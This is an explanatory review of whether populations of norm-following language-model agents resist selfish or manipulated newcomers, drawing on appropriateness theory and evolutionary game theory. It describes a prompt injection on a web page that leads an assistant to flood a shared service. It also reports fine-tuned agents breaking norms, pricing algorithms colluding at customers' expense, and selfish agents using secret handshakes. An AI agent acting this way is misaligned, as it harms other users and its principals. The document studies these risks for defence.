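# Can populations of norm-following AI agents resist selfish or manipulated entrants?

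## What counts as an invasion, and who the entrants are

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses actions on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. These agents increasingly buy from one another, negotiate and share online services, so how well each does depends on what the others do. They all gain when most of them refrain from taking advantage of each other, but a newcomer that exploits the rest may gain even more. Biologists and economists have long studied when cooperation survives such a newcomer. Language models change the question somewhat, because they often cooperate because of their instructions, their roles or the example of their peers, without calculating whether cooperation benefits them.

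*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. Many AI assistants, each working for a different user, share an online service that handles a limited number of requests. An assistant can consume aggressively for its user or restrain itself, and if too many consume aggressively, the service slows down for everyone. The assistants are anonymous to each other and have no channel for agreeing on rules. They also act too fast for users to approve each request, so users can only set a general policy. Suppose most of the assistants hold back because that is the custom, and one user instructs an assistant to get as much as it can.

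The established assistants are the residents, and a newcomer of another type is an entrant. An invasion is the spread of an initially rare type through the resident population, so a single greedy assistant is not yet an invasion, though it may still do damage. Willis and colleagues give the example of programs collecting training data for language models, which sent so many requests that they took some small code-hosting sites offline.

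### Why an agent would hold back

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of why an agent might restrain itself without being rewarded for it. In this theory, an agent chooses an action by answering three questions: What kind of situation is this? What kind of person am I? What does a person like me do in a situation like this? A language model can answer them in order by retrieving relevant memories, adding them to its prompt, and generating a likely continuation. The last answer is the action. An assistant on the shared service might conclude that the service is a common resource, that it is itself a considerate assistant, and that considerate assistants space out their requests.

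Economists usually assume that an agent lists its options, works out the consequences of each and picks the one with the highest expected value. A norm-following agent chooses by what is expected in the situation and may never compare payoffs. Leibo and colleagues offer this theory as a model of people too, which is a bolder claim than applying it to agents that run on language models. The theory is close to how those agents' software works, though it fits less well when developers have trained them by trial and error to score highly.

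In this theory, an agent's behaviour depends heavily on precedent. Suppose an agent's memory *m* contains records of others doing *a*, and we replace a fraction *f* of those records with records of others doing something else, *a′*. The agent is formally sensitive to convention if this change makes *a* less likely and *a′* more likely, with the probability of *a′* rising as *f* rises. The definition doesn't favour cooperative actions, so an assistant that restrains itself because its records are full of restraint should restrain itself less as records of greed accumulate.

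On this account, sanctioning keeps behaviour in place. Sanctions are words or actions that convey social approval or disapproval, and they can work without reaching the offender. If someone tells friends that a president behaved appallingly, the friends revise their idea of how presidents should act, even though the president never hears of it. Leibo and colleagues call a behaviour normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning, shared widely among strangers, encourages it or discourages the alternative. They conjecture that populations with established norms will tend to keep them, and that newcomers will adopt those norms, provided the newcomers recognise which actions are sanctions and complete patterns much as the residents do.

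That condition is hard to meet. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed a newcomer in simulated cafés, shops and similar places where a hidden, arbitrary rule governed such things as which door to use or how to queue. A red cross visible to everyone marked anyone who broke the rule. After 200 steps, the researchers tested whether the newcomer could finish an errand without breaking the rule, and the best of seven language models did so in 55.3% of test episodes. The models sometimes corrected themselves after being sanctioned but learned little from seeing others sanctioned, which is the kind of learning the theory relies on most. These newcomers had not been told to resist the rules, and an entrant with a reason to resist them is a harder case.

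### The objection and the reply

A norm that requires agents to give up some of their payoff seems easy to exploit. Unless something offsets that loss, an agent that ignores the norm earns more than the agents that follow it, and sooner or later someone will build or buy such an agent. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) gives an example from high-frequency trading, where the firm that reacts fastest to a price change captures the profit. A dedicated cable between Chicago and New York cut a signal's round trip from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. Firms spent money on this race without removing the opportunities they were chasing. Yet restraint could not last, because the first firm to buy a faster connection would take the profit and the others could not punish it.

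In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, a newer statement of the theory, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) call norms "inseparable from sanctioning". By that definition, the trading firms never had a norm of restraint to lose. Where sanctions exist, they can hold free riders in check, and Anagnou and Salge agree that sanctions can turn a situation in which everyone does best by defecting into one in which everyone does best by doing what the others do. They cite pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish undercutting with a temporary price war. The algorithms cooperated at customers' expense, but they show that artificial agents can sanction each other effectively.

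The reply succeeds partly by definition, and it leaves open whether a given population has sanctions that work on the entrant. In the 2026 paper, Leibo and colleagues treat a sanction mainly as information that changes what observers are likely to do next. That should work well on residents. An entrant instructed to maximize its user's gain might read the same disapproval and carry on, unless the disapproval leaves its user worse off. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose agents deal with other organisations' agents, an agent faces "no real consequences" for breaking an organisation's standards of conduct. Leibo and colleagues suggested in 2024 that sanctions among machines might involve access to data, computing power or the network. Even these are hard to apply on the shared service, because the assistants cannot tell which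 of them took too much.

The objection applies only to some shared practices. A convention is a shared way of acting that each agent prefers to follow as long as the others do. For example, where everyone drives on the right, a selfish driver who switches to the left gains nothing and probably crashes. A cooperative norm is a shared expectation to make a sacrifice for others, such as restraint on the shared service, and an agent could gain by breaking it. Leibo and colleagues define conventions by their cause, the weight of precedent, but they make a similar distinction because they hold that a convention alone cannot restrain behaviour that individuals would otherwise favour. So the fact that a population of agents keeps to an agreed vocabulary does not show that it could keep to an agreed sacrifice. Conventions can also be overturned. Leibo and colleagues cite an experiment with people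 in which a minority holding to a rival convention won over the whole group once it passed about 25%.

### Two kinds of entrant

A payoff-maximizing entrant is a newcomer that someone has instructed, selected or trained to gain as much as possible for its principal. Instruction is the easiest method. Willis and colleagues asked language models to produce game strategies, using words such as "selfish" and "opportunistic" in some requests and "altruistic" and "prosocial" in others. Appropriateness theory can explain such an entrant without assuming that it works differently from other agents. Leibo and colleagues argue that if a model's context states that the goal is to maximize quarterly profits, the model will continue with the actions that business writing associates with that goal. The entrant and the residents may therefore be the same model, with a difference of one sentence in their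 contexts.

Training can make an agent break norms even when it is told to follow them. The experiments in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) included agents fine-tuned, that is, trained further on selected examples, to be bad actors. The examples had nothing to do with the test environments, where the agents had explicit instructions to follow the norms. These agents still broke the norms at substantially higher rates than the agents meant to be good.

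In a manipulated agent, by contrast, someone other than its principal has altered its reading of its situation or task. Suppose an assistant on the shared service reads a web page on which an attacker has written that the request limit does not apply today. The assistant floods the service with requests, although its user never asked for that and may gain nothing from it. Leibo and colleagues describe jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to drop its rules, as cases in which the model forgets which role it is meant to play. They also recall Tay, a chatbot that a coordinated group of users trained in 2016 to speak offensively. A manipulated agent need not be new to the population, since a malicious message can also manipulate a long-standing resident.

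The distinction matters for defence because a large enough fine gives a payoff-maximizing agent a reason to comply, but may have no effect on an agent acting on information that no rule applies. The survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) draws a roughly similar distinction. It lists selection pressures, which can favour undesirable dispositions, separately from multi-agent security, which covers attacks on and through agents.

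An agent can do harm even if nobody made it selfish or hijacked it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a gap between what a principal specifies and what an agent does. Because of this gap, an agent may pursue its task in a harmful way that its principal neither requested nor knows about. Such an agent may affect other users of the service in much the same way as a selfish or hijacked one.

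### Exploitation, selection and conversion

Researchers who report that a selfish agent "won" can mean different things. One is exploitation, where an entrant earns more than the residents it interacts with. If the greedy assistant gets 200 requests answered in an hour while each of its neighbours gets 90, it is exploiting them, whatever happens afterwards.

Selection is the growth of a type because people or programs copy, keep or buy higher earners more often. For example, a user might hear that a colleague's assistant gets faster results with a selfish instruction, and switch to the same instruction. Willis and colleagues simulate this kind of copying. In another simulation, from *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), a type becomes more common when it earns more than the population average and rarer when it earns less. A type can therefore earn more than its partners and still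 become rarer.

Conversion happens when residents change their own behaviour after contact with an entrant or its messages. *PAVE* (2026), a proposed design for simulated characters that run on language models, describes how this can happen. One agent breaks a rule, and nearby agents see that nothing follows. Each then expects more rule-breaking, which makes it more likely to break the rule too. The behaviour spreads even though no user has switched assistants and no agent has left. This route is especially important for language models. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) explains that simple rule-based agents adapt by copying strategies that earn more, whereas language-model agents adapt through what they read in the course of their work.

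Conversion includes self-defence as well as imitation. A resident that stops cooperating because it keeps losing has converted, and so has one that picks up a habit of defecting from others. A fall in the rate of cooperation is not enough to distinguish the two. Selection and conversion can both end with a population of defectors, but blocking the copying of high earners would stop only selection.

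### The four games

Most of the evidence comes from small games in which each player either cooperates or defects. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does (5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, 1 rather than 0 if the other defects), but two defectors each score less than two cooperators.

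Repeated play changes the payoffs. Suppose the residents play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the partner's last move. Over ten rounds, a constant defector gets 5 points once and 1 point nine times, for a total of 14, while its tit-for-tat partner gets 9. The defector has exploited its partner, but it has earned less than half of the 30 points each resident gets when two residents play each other. Whether the defector can spread then depends on who meets whom and how often, which evolutionary theory studies.

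With the same payoffs, suppose a sanction takes *s* points from a player who defects against a cooperator. Defection then yields 5 − *s*, so if *s* is larger than 2, cooperating is the best response to a cooperator. Defecting is still the best response to a defector, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection can both last. Anagnou and Salge have this change in mind. Leibo and colleagues caution that players in the repeated game know each other and remember the past, whereas norms in their sense govern strangers who may never meet again.

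Willis and colleagues give exact rules for the other three games, which involve groups. In the public goods game, cooperators contribute to a common fund, which grows and is then split equally among all *n* players. A player's payoff is the number of cooperators times *k*/*n*, plus 1 if that player defected. With *k* = 2 and four players, a defector keeps 1 point and loses only half a point from its share of the fund. With 64 players it loses about 0.03, so the temptation to defect grows with group size.

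In the collective-risk game, a disaster strikes unless at least *m* players contribute. Everyone gets *k* points if enough do, and each defector gets 1 extra point whether or not disaster strikes. With four players, *m* = 2 and *k* = 2, a third or fourth contribution adds nothing, so a player can withhold it without hurting anyone. When exactly two contribute, a contributor who quits drops from 2 points to 1, and the other three players lose 2 points each. The players' problem is therefore partly one of sacrifice and partly one of deciding who contributes.

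The common-pool resource game adds a stock that players can exhaust, such as a forest. Each round, a restrained player takes 1/(2*n*) of the stock and a defector takes twice that. The remaining stock, *S′*, then grows by 2*S′*(1 − *S′*/*k*), up to the capacity *k*, which Willis and colleagues set at 4*n* (16 for four players). The table gives the payoffs for one round of each game, starting from a full stock in the common-pool game.

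| Game | All cooperate | One defects | All defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (two players) | 3 each | Defector 5, partner 0 | 1 each |
| Public goods (four players) | 2 each | Defector 2.5, others 1.5 | 1 each |
| Collective risk (four players) | 2 each | Defector 3, others 2 | 1 each |
| Common-pool resource (four players) | 2 each; stock returns to 16 | Defector 4, others 2; stock returns to 13.5 | 4 each; stock gone for good |

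In the common-pool game, the damage builds up over time. If one of the four players defects in every round and the others never react, the stock shrinks, and from the thirteenth round on the defector gets less than the 2 points per round it would have had if all four had shown restraint. Over the 20 rounds that Willis and colleagues use, the defector still gets about 46 points, more than the 40 it would have had with restraint from everyone. Each of the other three gets about 23.

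In all three group games, Willis and colleagues let players see only how many others cooperated in the previous round, not which ones. A resident can therefore respond to a defector only by withdrawing its own cooperation, which also hurts the other residents.

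## Evolutionary theory: when a rare entrant can spread

Over ten rounds, a constant defector earns 14 points against a tit-for-tat player, who earns 9. Whether defectors spread depends on how their 14 points compare with the 30 that residents typically earn, not with their opponents' 9. Evolutionary game theory makes this comparison exact. Biologists developed it to study animals, where a type becomes more common by leaving more offspring, but the same mathematics applies when people or firms copy whoever earns most.

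### The conditions for stability

In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price set out to explain why fighting animals often limit their aggression. Their central concept was the evolutionarily stable strategy, a strategy that, once common, no rare alternative can displace by earning more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives the exact conditions. Let π(A | B) be the payoff of an agent that plays A against an agent that plays B. A resident strategy R is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy E, one of these holds:

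- π(R | R) > π(E | R)
- π(R | R) = π(E | R), and π(R | E) > π(E | E)

While entrants are rare, nearly everyone's partner is a resident. The first condition therefore compares what an entrant gets from residents with what residents get from each other. The second condition applies when these are equal, and the outcome then depends on the few meetings that involve a second entrant. Neither condition compares π(E | R) with π(R | E), the payoffs to the two sides of a single meeting. That comparison measures exploitation, and an entrant can get more than the resident in every such meeting and still die out.

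An equivalent definition uses an invasion barrier, a share of entrants below which residents earn more on average than entrants do, counting everyone's meetings across the mixed population. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if it has such a barrier. A large enough group of entrants may still win.

The replicator equation describes what happens from any starting point. If a type makes up a share *x* of the population, its members earn *f* on average and the whole population earns *f̄* on average, then

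d*x*/d*t* = *x*(*f* − *f̄*).

In the replicator equation, a type's share of the population grows when its fitness is above the population average and shrinks when it is below. The equation assumes that the population is large enough for chance effects to average out and that all members are equally likely to meet one another.

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a cooperator earns 3*x* on average and a defector earns 5*x* + (1 − *x*), or 1 + 4*x*, where *x* is the share of the population that cooperates. The defector earns more at every value of *x*, so a population of cooperators has no invasion barrier. In theory, defectors spread from any starting share until everyone earns 1 instead of 3.

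An entrant can also spread without taking over. In the Hawk-Dove game, which Maynard Smith and Price analysed, two animals compete for a resource worth *V*. Two doves share it, a hawk takes it from a dove, and two hawks fight until one is injured and loses *C*, which is more than *V*. A lone hawk among doves gets *V* while doves average *V*/2, so hawks spread. As hawks become common, they fight each other more often, and they stop spreading when they make up *V*/*C* of the population. If *V* is 4 and *C* is 10, hawks stop spreading at 40%.

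### Tit-for-tat against constant defection

Repetition can protect cooperators. If the same two players meet again after each round with probability *w*, their relationship lasts 1/(1 − *w*) rounds on average. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) explains why the uncertain ending matters. Rational players who knew which round was the last would defect in it, since nobody could retaliate afterwards. They would then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

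Two tit-for-tat players earn 3 points each in every round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − *w*). A constant defector earns 5 from a tit-for-tat player in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). When *w* is greater than 1/2, a rare defector earns less than the residents, so tit-for-tat resists constant defection.

The table gives the expected totals for *w* = 0.7, when a relationship lasts three and a third rounds on average. It includes unconditional cooperators, which become important below.

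| Payoff to | against tit-for-tat | against an unconditional cooperator | against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 10 | 10 | 2.33 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Constant defector | 7.33 | 16.67 | 3.33 |

The defector scores 5 points more than its opponent in every meeting with a tit-for-tat player. But it earns only 7.33 while the typical resident earns 10, so it would die out if players copied strategies that earn more.

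Defectors do better as they become common, because they lose less than tit-for-tat players do when they meet a defector. If tit-for-tat players make up a share *x* of the population, they earn 10*x* + 2.33(1 − *x*) and defectors earn 7.33*x* + 3.33(1 − *x*). These are equal when *x* is 3/11, or about 27%, so defectors win only if they start above about 73% of the population. For other values of *w*, the break-even share of tit-for-tat players is (1 − *w*)/(3*w* − 1). It is half the population when *w* = 0.6 and only 6% when *w* = 0.9, so longer relationships make the residents much safer.

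When relationships are short, an agent that defects in every other round can be a more dangerous entrant than one that always defects. It collects 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on from tit-for-tat, and earns more than the residents unless *w* is at least 2/3. *Chaos, cheating and cooperation* (Brembs 1996), a review of this literature, gives the general condition. Tit-for-tat also requires each player to recognise its partner and remember what that partner did, which the anonymous assistants on the shared service described earlier cannot do.

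### Cooperators who never retaliate

Suppose some residents cooperate whatever their partners do. They earn 10 with each other and with tit-for-tat players, the same as everyone else, so selection does not act against them and their share stays constant under the replicator equation.

In a finite population, copying is noisy, so when two strategies earn the same payoff, their shares rise and fall by chance. Biologists call this neutral drift. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, simulated 20 agents that copied one another and occasionally tried a random strategy. The population cooperated much of the time, while the mix of tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators drifted. Defectors invaded when chance had produced enough unconditional cooperators.

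By the table's figures, if unconditional cooperators make up a share *y* of the residents, a rare defector earns 7.33(1 − *y*) + 16.67*y*. The defector spreads when this exceeds the residents' 10, which happens once *y* passes 2/7, or about 29%. The general threshold is 1 − 1/(2*w*). Longer relationships raise it, but never above one half, so a rare defector will always spread if more than half of the residents cooperate unconditionally.

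The outcome then depends on how many residents still retaliate. Spreading defectors hurt unconditional cooperators most, because an unconditional cooperator earns 0 against a defector while tit-for-tat earns 2.33. The unconditional cooperators therefore dwindle, and defectors meet fewer of the opponents they gain most from. Solving the replicator equation for these three types gives a second threshold at 4/7, or about 57%. If rare defectors arrive when unconditional cooperators make up between 2/7 and 4/7 of the residents, the defectors spread for a time and then die out. Above 4/7, they take over entirely. Starting from an even split of residents, defectors grow to about 44% of the population before they collapse, leaving only about 4% of the survivors as unconditional cooperators, and an observer who stopped watching at the peak could easily think the invasion was permanent.

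Norm-following agents can cooperate conditionally or unconditionally. One assistant might limit its use of the shared service because others do, and stop limiting it when they stop. Another might limit its use because its instructions describe it as considerate, and continue whatever the others do. While everyone cooperates, the two behave identically, so a long record of restraint doesn't show which kind is more common. The population can also lose its capacity to retaliate during that time, because nothing preserves it. For example, a developer who trained an assistant to be more forgiving would see no loss in its performance until a selfish entrant arrived.

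Leibo and colleagues' test of sensitivity to convention would distinguish the two assistants. The test replaces records of one behaviour in an agent's memory with records of another. But an agent can be sensitive to convention without being well protected against defectors. Tit-for-tat withdraws cooperation only from the partner that defected. An agent that follows how others generally behave may withdraw it from everyone, or may keep cooperating with a defector because most other agents cooperate.

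### Why no strategy is fully stable

Tit-for-tat fails the second stability condition, because unconditional cooperators match its payoff both against it and against each other. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, proved that no pure strategy is evolutionarily stable. A pure strategy responds to each history with a definite move rather than by chance. Lorberbaum later extended the proof to strategies that randomise.

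Brembs explains the argument with two entrants. The first is tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. It and tit-for-tat always cooperate with each other, so they earn the same. The second is suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. Against ordinary tit-for-tat, this leads the two to take turns defecting, and at *w* = 0.7 the ordinary player earns 6.86 in total. Tit-for-two-tats doesn't retaliate against the first defection, so both sides cooperate from the second round on, and it earns 7. If errors or experiments keep a few suspicious players in the population, tit-for-two-tats gains a small advantage and can replace tit-for-tat. But tit-for-two-tats is also easier to exploit, because a player that defects every other round never triggers retaliation and earns 13.92 from it at the same *w*.

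More generally, any resident strategy has situations that never arise while everyone uses it. An entrant can behave differently in those situations without losing anything, and a third strategy can then create them. García and van Veelen call this an indirect invasion, and they cite their earlier proof that no strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma resists every indirect invasion. Making the agents more sophisticated doesn't help, because the proof covers strategies of any complexity.

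The same process can restore cooperation. In a population of constant defectors, suspicious tit-for-tat also defects in every round, so it earns the same payoff and can spread by chance. Once it is common enough, a strategy that cooperates in the first two rounds before copying its partner can draw it into cooperation and spread. When García and van Veelen simulated populations of 512 and 1,024 agents, average payoffs repeatedly fell and rose as cooperation collapsed and returned.

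*Evolution of Conformity in Social Dilemmas* finds similar cycles among conditional cooperators, which it treats as conformists. In its model, strategies change in small steps. Cooperation could become stable if relationships lasted long enough and the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection added up to more than the two payoffs from a one-sided defection. With the payoffs used here, 3 + 1 is less than 5 + 0, so the population would swing between cooperation and defection. Public goods games produced the same swings.

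These results are less discouraging than they sound, because full stability is a demanding standard and a population that cooperates for most of a long cycle may still serve its members well. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (Boyd, 1989) showed that if players always have some chance of making an error, a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable after all. It must be the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Occasional errors create situations that would otherwise never arise, so a strategy that handles them badly does worse and can't spread by drift. For a population of agents, this suggests staging occasional defections to detect any agent that has lost the ability to respond.

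### Entrants that recognise each other

So far the entrants have treated everyone alike. Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, considered an entrant that sends a signal, which doesn't lower its payoff and which residents ignore. It plays the residents' own strategy against anyone who doesn't signal, so it does as well against residents as they do against each other. When it meets another signaller, it switches to a strategy that gives both a higher payoff. Robson showed that such an entrant can destroy any evolutionarily stable strategy that yields less than another stable strategy in the same game. This mechanism, known as the secret handshake, can let a few cooperators spread in a population of defectors, provided that cooperation is stable once established.

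Selfish entrants can use a handshake too. Suppose that, in the earlier example with tit-for-tat residents and *w* = 0.7, entrants defect against residents but play tit-for-tat with one another. An entrant then earns 7.33 from a resident and 10 from another entrant, while a resident earns 10 from a resident and 2.33 from an entrant. Entrants still earn less than residents while they are rare, but the share they need to reach before they outearn residents falls from about 73% to about 26%. Selfish agents that can recognise each other are therefore a much greater threat than the same number acting alone.

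A selfish agent could try to exploit the group by copying its signal and then defecting. This works in a one-shot game, but in the repeated game it earns the agent only 7.33 from a group member, compared with 10 for cooperating. Song, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system*, simulated agents that could send a free cooperative signal before a one-shot game of this type. The eight available strategies included signalling and then defecting. When every agent could meet every other, cooperation failed completely unless agents sometimes tried a strategy at random, and even then it rose only slightly.

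Residents can also use handshakes to resist invasion. *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2018) tested every pair of 164 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other in simulated populations. The strategies best at resisting invasion used handshakes to recognize their own kind. Some of these handshakes had emerged during training without being designed. The best invaders were strategies that the researchers had trained to maximize total payoff.

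### The chances of a single newcomer

In a finite population, a disadvantaged type can replace even an evolutionarily stable strategy, because the few agents that get copied may happen to be of that type. Researchers therefore calculate a fixation probability, the chance that the copies of one newcomer take over the whole population.

Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, use a population of constant size *N*. At each step one agent gains a copy, with a chance proportional to its fitness, and the copy replaces an agent picked at random. Fitness is a fixed baseline plus some weight times the agent's average payoff. If *f*ᵢ is the fitness of an entrant when there are *i* entrants, and *g*ᵢ is the fitness of a resident at that point, the fixation probability is

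ρ = 1 / (1 + Σₖ Πᵢ *g*ᵢ/*f*ᵢ),

where the sum runs over *k* from 1 to *N* − 1 and each product runs over *i* from 1 to *k*. For a newcomer with no advantage or disadvantage, every ratio is 1 and the formula reduces to 1/*N*. This is the natural benchmark, because some agent's descendants must eventually take over by chance alone, and each agent is equally likely to be the one. If ρ is above 1/*N*, selection helps the newcomer replace the residents.

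Suppose the population is large, payoffs have only a weak effect on fitness, and each of two strategies is the best reply to itself, so that either one resists a few entrants. Selection then helps a single newcomer take over if its type would outearn the residents at a share of one third. In the example with *w* = 0.7, tit-for-tat outearns constant defection at any share above 27%, so selection helps a single tit-for-tat player replace a population of defectors, even though constant defection is evolutionarily stable by the 1973 definition. Defectors need a share above 73% to outearn tit-for-tat, so selection works against a single defector among tit-for-tat players.

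Population size also matters. With the same payoffs and weak selection, the formula from Nowak and colleagues implies that tit-for-tat has an advantage over constant defectors only in populations of 25 or more, and that a lone defector has an advantage over tit-for-tat players only in populations of five or fewer. In a very small population, a defector that leaves its partner with 2.33 points instead of 10 has hurt a large share of its competition. An experiment that places one selfish agent in a group of four may therefore overstate what such an agent could achieve among thousands.

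The selfish group with a handshake does better than either. Its threshold is 26%, below one third, and with these payoffs selection helps a single member take over a tit-for-tat population of any size.

A newcomer can beat the benchmark and still be unlikely to take over. In a population of 1,000 the benchmark is 0.1%, so a newcomer with twice that chance still fails 998 times in 1,000. But a takeover becomes more likely if new entrants keep arriving. The expected number of takeovers is the number of arrivals multiplied by ρ, and arrivals may be very frequent where anyone can create an agent cheaply.

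### Conventions and tipping points

The threat to a convention is different, because a rare agent that deviates from it earns less than those that follow it. Suppose agents meet in pairs and each uses one of two message formats. Each earns 1 if both use the established format, 2 if both use the rival format, and 0 if their formats differ. A single agent that switches to the rival format earns 0, while the residents earn 1. A selfish agent would therefore keep using the established format, even though everyone would earn more if they all switched.

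When a share *p* of the population uses the rival format, an agent expects a payoff of 2*p* from using it and 1 − *p* from using the established format. Switching gives the higher payoff if *p* exceeds one third. In general, a rival worth *v* times as much as the established format needs a share above 1/(1 + *v*), so a rival of equal value needs more than half. Above the threshold, each agent that switches makes switching more attractive to the rest, and the population moves to the rival format.

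The loss from a mismatch can outweigh the gain from a match. Suppose the established format always gives its user a payoff of 1, because any agent can read it, while the rival gives 2 on a match and −3 on a mismatch. An agent now does better with the rival only if more than 80% of the population uses it. Game theorists call a convention risk-dominant if it is the better choice for an agent that expects half the population to use each one. In this second example, the established format is risk-dominant, although agents would all do better if they all used the rival.

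Even when each early deviant loses, a population could cross such a threshold if enough agents made mistakes at the same time. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, modelled agents that see only part of what others have done, choose their best reply to it and occasionally err. When errors are very rare, the population typically spends almost all its time in one particular convention, which Young calls stochastically stable. Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, reached a similar result for populations in which successful strategies grow and mutations keep occurring. In games with two strategies, each the best reply to itself, a large population ends up with the risk-dominant one.

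The reason is that switching to the better format takes fewer simultaneous mistakes than switching back. With 30 agents in the first example, where a mismatch gives a payoff of zero, switching to the better format takes 11 mistakes, just over a third of the population, while switching back takes 21. If each agent errs with a small probability ε, the probabilities of these switches are roughly proportional to ε¹¹ and ε²¹. As errors become rarer, the first switch becomes more likely relative to the second, and the population spends a larger share of its time with the better format.

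Unequal conventions are easier to dislodge than equal ones. Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, gives the example of property in marriage. If the man owns everything, he gets 5 and she gets 1; if the woman does, the payoffs are reversed. Joint ownership gives each of them 3, and couples who can't agree get nothing. Sole ownership by men is dislodged if just over a quarter of men start proposing joint ownership, since women then do better by accepting it. Dislodging joint ownership takes more than three eighths of one sex proposing to give up their property. By the same logic, a convention among AI agents that serves one group of principals poorly should be more fragile than one that serves all of them fairly well.

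These are predictions about the very long run. With ε at 1%, it would take hundreds of trillions of periods for 11 of the 30 agents to make mistakes simultaneously. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) notes earlier findings that the wait can be extremely long, though it is shorter when a population can change in a series of small steps. It also cites a proof that, with suitably chosen error rates, any stable convention can become the one that lasts. This proof complicates predictions about AI agents, because agents that run on the same model may make the same mistake at the same moment, and an update to that model could change the behavior of all of them at once.

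A minority that never yields can tip a population at a much smaller share than ordinary deviants need. Ordinary deviants return to the convention when they find they do better with it, but committed agents stay with the rival format even when they do worse. If everyone else knew exactly how common each format was, the minority would still have to reach the usual threshold alone, which is one half for two formats of equal value. Agents with limited information are easier to sway. Suppose each uncommitted agent looks at the latest choices of three others picked at random and copies the majority. In a large population, the threshold is then one ninth. A committed minority of 10% raises the rival's total share to only about 17%, while a minority of 12% eventually wins over everyone. This happens because small samples sometimes make the minority look like a majority, and each agent misled this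 way makes the rival format more likely to appear in other agents' samples. Larger samples push the threshold back towards one half, so the 25% that Leibo and colleagues cite from an experiment with people is not a general constant. Later experiments test how committed groups of language-model agents compare.

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a committed minority of cooperators could not lead the others to cooperate if the others choose by payoff. Defection earns more than cooperation whatever share of the population cooperates, so there is no threshold above which the others would switch.

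### Where AI agents depart from the models

The assumption that agents meet at random is the easiest to check, and departures from it can help either cooperators or defectors. In the one-shot game, rare defectors lose their advantage if more than half of their meetings are with each other, because they then average less than the 3 points that cooperators earn among themselves. In the simulations by Song and colleagues, signalling sustained cooperation when agents played only with their neighbours on a network, because cooperators could form clusters.

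Selfish agents may also choose whom to meet. Brembs reviews models of defectors that leave a partner as soon as it stops cooperating. The defector takes 5 points in the first round and leaves before the partner can retaliate. It averages 2.5 points per round if it needs a full round to find its next victim, which is less than the residents' 3, but 5 if it finds one at once. An online agent that can open a new account in seconds is much closer to the second case. A high *w* among the residents does not protect them from entrants that can set their own *w* to zero.

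Copying by payoff is a stronger assumption. Song and colleagues use a common rule in which an agent compares its total payoff φᵢ with a neighbour's φⱼ and adopts the neighbour's strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp(β(φᵢ − φⱼ))). When β is large, agents almost always copy a higher earner and almost never copy a lower one. A business choosing an assistant may behave a little like this, but it may not know what other assistants earn and will also care about price, reputation and ease of use. Some types spread without earning anything. An attacker who hijacks three quarters of a tit-for-tat population crosses the 73% barrier, although no hijacked agent ever outearned a resident. After that, copying by payoff would favour defection and complete the takeover.

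Even if payoffs did drive copying, nobody has a full list of the strategies that might arrive. García and Traulsen point out that stabilising cooperation is relatively easy when all the possible invaders are known. Theorists usually study only a handful of strategies. When García and Traulsen replaced the three in the table with every strategy that conditions on the opponent's last move, cooperation fell modestly but noticeably. They doubt that the inner workings of commercial agents will ever be fully transparent, so designers will have to prepare for entrants they can't describe in advance.

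The assumption of fixed types is the hardest to defend for language models. In the replicator equation, a defector stays a defector and only the numbers of each type change. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied every payoff in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000. This leaves the incentives intact, and in the replicator equation it changes only the speed of evolution, not its path. They ran 10,000 games in five languages with five commercial models, each playing against a copy of itself. Cooperation rates shifted substantially with the scale, often in opposite directions for different models. When no payoff exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative.

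An instruction to be selfish may therefore produce a defector in one setting and a cooperator in another, and a population that looks stable at small stakes may not be stable at large ones. Han and colleagues also found that a model's next move generally depended more on its own previous move than on its partner's. If that holds more widely, many language-model agents do not reliably answer defection with defection, which is how tit-for-tat resists defectors, and the thresholds for unconditional cooperators may apply to them better.

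## Simulations in which successful agents are copied

Evolutionary theory uses what each strategy earns against the others to predict whether an entrant will spread or die out, but theorists usually choose the strategies themselves. Researchers now ask language models for strategies instead, measure what these strategies earn against each other, and simulate a population whose members imitate higher earners.

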